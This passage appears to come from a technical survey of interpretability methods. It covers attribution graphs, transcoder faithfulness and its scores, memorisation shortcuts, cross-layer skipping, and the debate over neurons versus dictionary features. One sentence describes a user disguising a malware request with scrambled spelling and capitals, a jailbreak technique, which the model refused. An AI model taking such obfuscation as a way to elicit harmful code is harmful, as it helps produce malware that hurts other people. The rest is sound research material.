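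"Circuit Tracing" first replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model at once with sparse features. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded obvious continuations. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. That is impressive for such a large change, but on the other half, an explanation based on the replacement model would account for a different answer from the one the original gave.

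They therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. It keeps the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run and adds a constant equal to whatever the transcoder missed. Its output on that prompt then exactly matches the original model's.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

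A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is how much each unit of it adds to the input of t. A positive edge pushes t up and a negative edge pushes it down. If the edges into a feature are +3.0, +1.2 and −0.7 from other features and +0.5 from an error, its total input is exactly 4.0.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and then to the output.

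The local model matches the original model exactly on the prompt only because of the added constants. Suppose an MLP layer adds 5 in some direction and the transcoder's features add 4.2. The local model adds the missing 0.8 as a constant. If a researcher then halves an earlier feature, the real layer might add only 1 while the transcoder's features add 2.1. The constant is still 0.8, so the local model adds 2.9 instead of 1.

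Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, especially in size. The graphs were still useful for predicting which features influence which others, since the predicted influence between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

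An error node also has edges leading out of it but none leading in, so a decision can't be traced back to the prompt through it. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph showed features associated with refusal but not what had activated them.

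Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model made that choice by attending to option B, and the graph takes the attention pattern as given. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2 by training more transcoders to reproduce the attention patterns from sparse features.

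### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error.

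The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If an output gets 80% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt, the completeness score is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

More recently, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software for training cross-layer transcoders and reported higher scores on two small models:

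| Type | Model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer | Anthropic's 18-layer model | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Anthropic's 18-layer model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The table is only a rough guide to progress because the models differ and the scores for the 18-layer model come from one representative prompt. Draye and colleagues still freeze the attention patterns, so a score of 0.95 excludes any effects that act through those patterns.

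Cutting a graph down to a readable size also lowers its scores. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70. Both scores ignore the signs of the edges, so they can't show whether large positive and negative influences cancel. Most importantly, they measure how well features account for the replacement model, so a graph could have perfect scores and still show a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

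### A correct output from the wrong mechanism

Olah built a small example of this. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which it calculates with two neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of whose entries were zero, learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a feature that activated on p and produced the whole answer. It also changed its ordinary features for the first three numbers so that they stayed inactive on p.

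The sparsity penalty favours memorising p because the memorised solution needs only one active feature to handle it, while the ordinary solution needs three. In Olah's tests, memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the memorised feature is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and writes its value to each of the first three outputs. On p its value is 1, so the outputs are correct. But raising x₁ by 0.1 should change only the first output:

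| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised feature | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An explanation based on the transcoder would credit x₁ and x₃ for the second output, although the original layer calculates that output from x₂ alone. A substitution test on the training data would not detect this error, because the transcoder's outputs are correct on that data.

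The slopes reveal the difference. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. On p, the first three rows and columns of the original layer's table have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's table has ones everywhere. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Computing whole Jacobians would be too slow for a large model, so the penalty can instead compare how the two networks respond to a tiny step in a random direction v, averaged over many directions. With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

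Olah presents this as a preliminary result with several open problems. A transcoder might learn to produce the right slopes artificially, using features with large weights that are barely active. If the original layer uses the same neurons for several concepts, some of its slopes may be side effects that a clear explanation should leave out. Matching slopes also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder will respond as the original layer does to large changes such as ablations.

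### Why cross-layer transcoders may skip steps

Olah's example has a single layer, which limits how much the transcoder's method can differ from the original. In a deep model with one transcoder per layer, each transcoder has to produce the right result before the next one starts. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this restriction because an early feature can write directly to a much later layer.

Suppose one layer of a model turns "Lyon" into "France" and a later layer turns "France" into "euro". A cross-layer feature for "Lyon" could write "France" at the first layer and "euro" at the later one. The outputs would be correct, but the graph would show no path from "France" to "euro". If a researcher changed "France" to "Japan" between the two layers, the model would switch to "yen", but this feature would still write "euro".

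The training penalty favours the shortcut. For each active feature, Ameisen and colleagues charge

tanh(c × length of everything it writes × activation)

where c is a constant, and the length is that of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. If each output vector has length 1 and the activations are 1, two separate features cost 2 tanh(c). One feature that writes both vectors costs only tanh(√2 c), because the joined vector has length √2. The shortcut therefore costs between 50% and 71% as much, depending on c. In a hand-built network with a known two-step computation, training did produce such a shortcut. The cross-layer transcoder stopped using second-layer features altogether and still reproduced every output.

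In real models, the evidence is less direct. For one prompt, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps in the graph Ameisen and colleagues made with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph they made with separate transcoders. Shorter paths are an advantage when successive layers repeat a feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But they also saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph left this out. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

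A missing intermediate step in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. A better test would be to compare the graph with one from separate transcoders, or to ablate the suspected step in the original model.

### Neurons or dictionary features

All these methods assume that a learned dictionary is a better starting point than the model's own neurons. Several researchers challenged this assumption in late 2026.

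Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because the two often have different meanings. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with higher shares in larger models.

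Neuron features also accounted for nearly all the similarity between the transcoder's mechanism and the original layer's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Even the full transcoder therefore matched the original layer's Jacobian poorly, which suggests that Olah's concern applies beyond toy models.

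The other features were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, from different random starting points. Only about 22,000 features appeared both times, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting each sign separately). In some transcoders, many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting values.

In the substitution test, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's strongest neurons and added a trained linear correction. This preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures.

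Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked, for 1,500 two-word phrases, whether the best unit was most active on the phrase itself. This was true of 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. It is unclear whether the original model uses such specific features or the transcoder adds them because they help with reconstruction. The researchers compared slopes and did not systematically test larger interventions, so a feature that looks unfaithful by slope could still have a predictable effect when ablated.

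In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata more broadly questions the evidence for superposition. Much of the early evidence came from an image model called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the model's design and to weak tools for studying neurons. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. On this view, researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second model to untangle them.

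Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token of a Qwen model, leaving one always-active component untouched, the loss rose by 2.9%.

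inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by applying the same limit on the loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. An explanation that listed them all would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points to the choice of prompts as another issue, since part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with one job in ordinary text might have another in rare text.

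Anthropic published results on the same question in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

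Neurons also did reasonably well in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons have an important advantage over dictionary features for explanations. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, just as a dictionary feature adds zⱼdⱼ to a reconstruction. But the model itself computes the neuron's activation, and the neurons' contributions add up to the layer's output with no reconstruction error. A neuron's signed contribution can therefore be part of an exact account of the layer, although it is still only a direct contribution.

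These findings weaken the case for using dictionaries to explain what MLP layers compute. They also fit with Arora and colleagues' result that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features. Marks and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in their circuits, but they also counted individual entries of the residual stream as neurons. Those entries are not MLP neurons and may be much harder to interpret.

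The findings are less informative about SAEs on the residual stream, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test. The residual stream has no neurons of its own. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe families of logical tasks where a network needs more width to compute the results than to store them. A model could therefore have mostly clear neurons and still store features in superposition. Someone explaining a decision from a single residual-stream vector would still need a dictionary or some other way to split it into features, but could check the important features against the neurons that wrote them.

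*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term project of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. This change doesn't settle whether neurons or dictionary features are the better units. In such investigations, the aim is often to find what drove a particular action, and a partial explanation can be enough if researchers have tested the parts it relies on by intervening in the original model.
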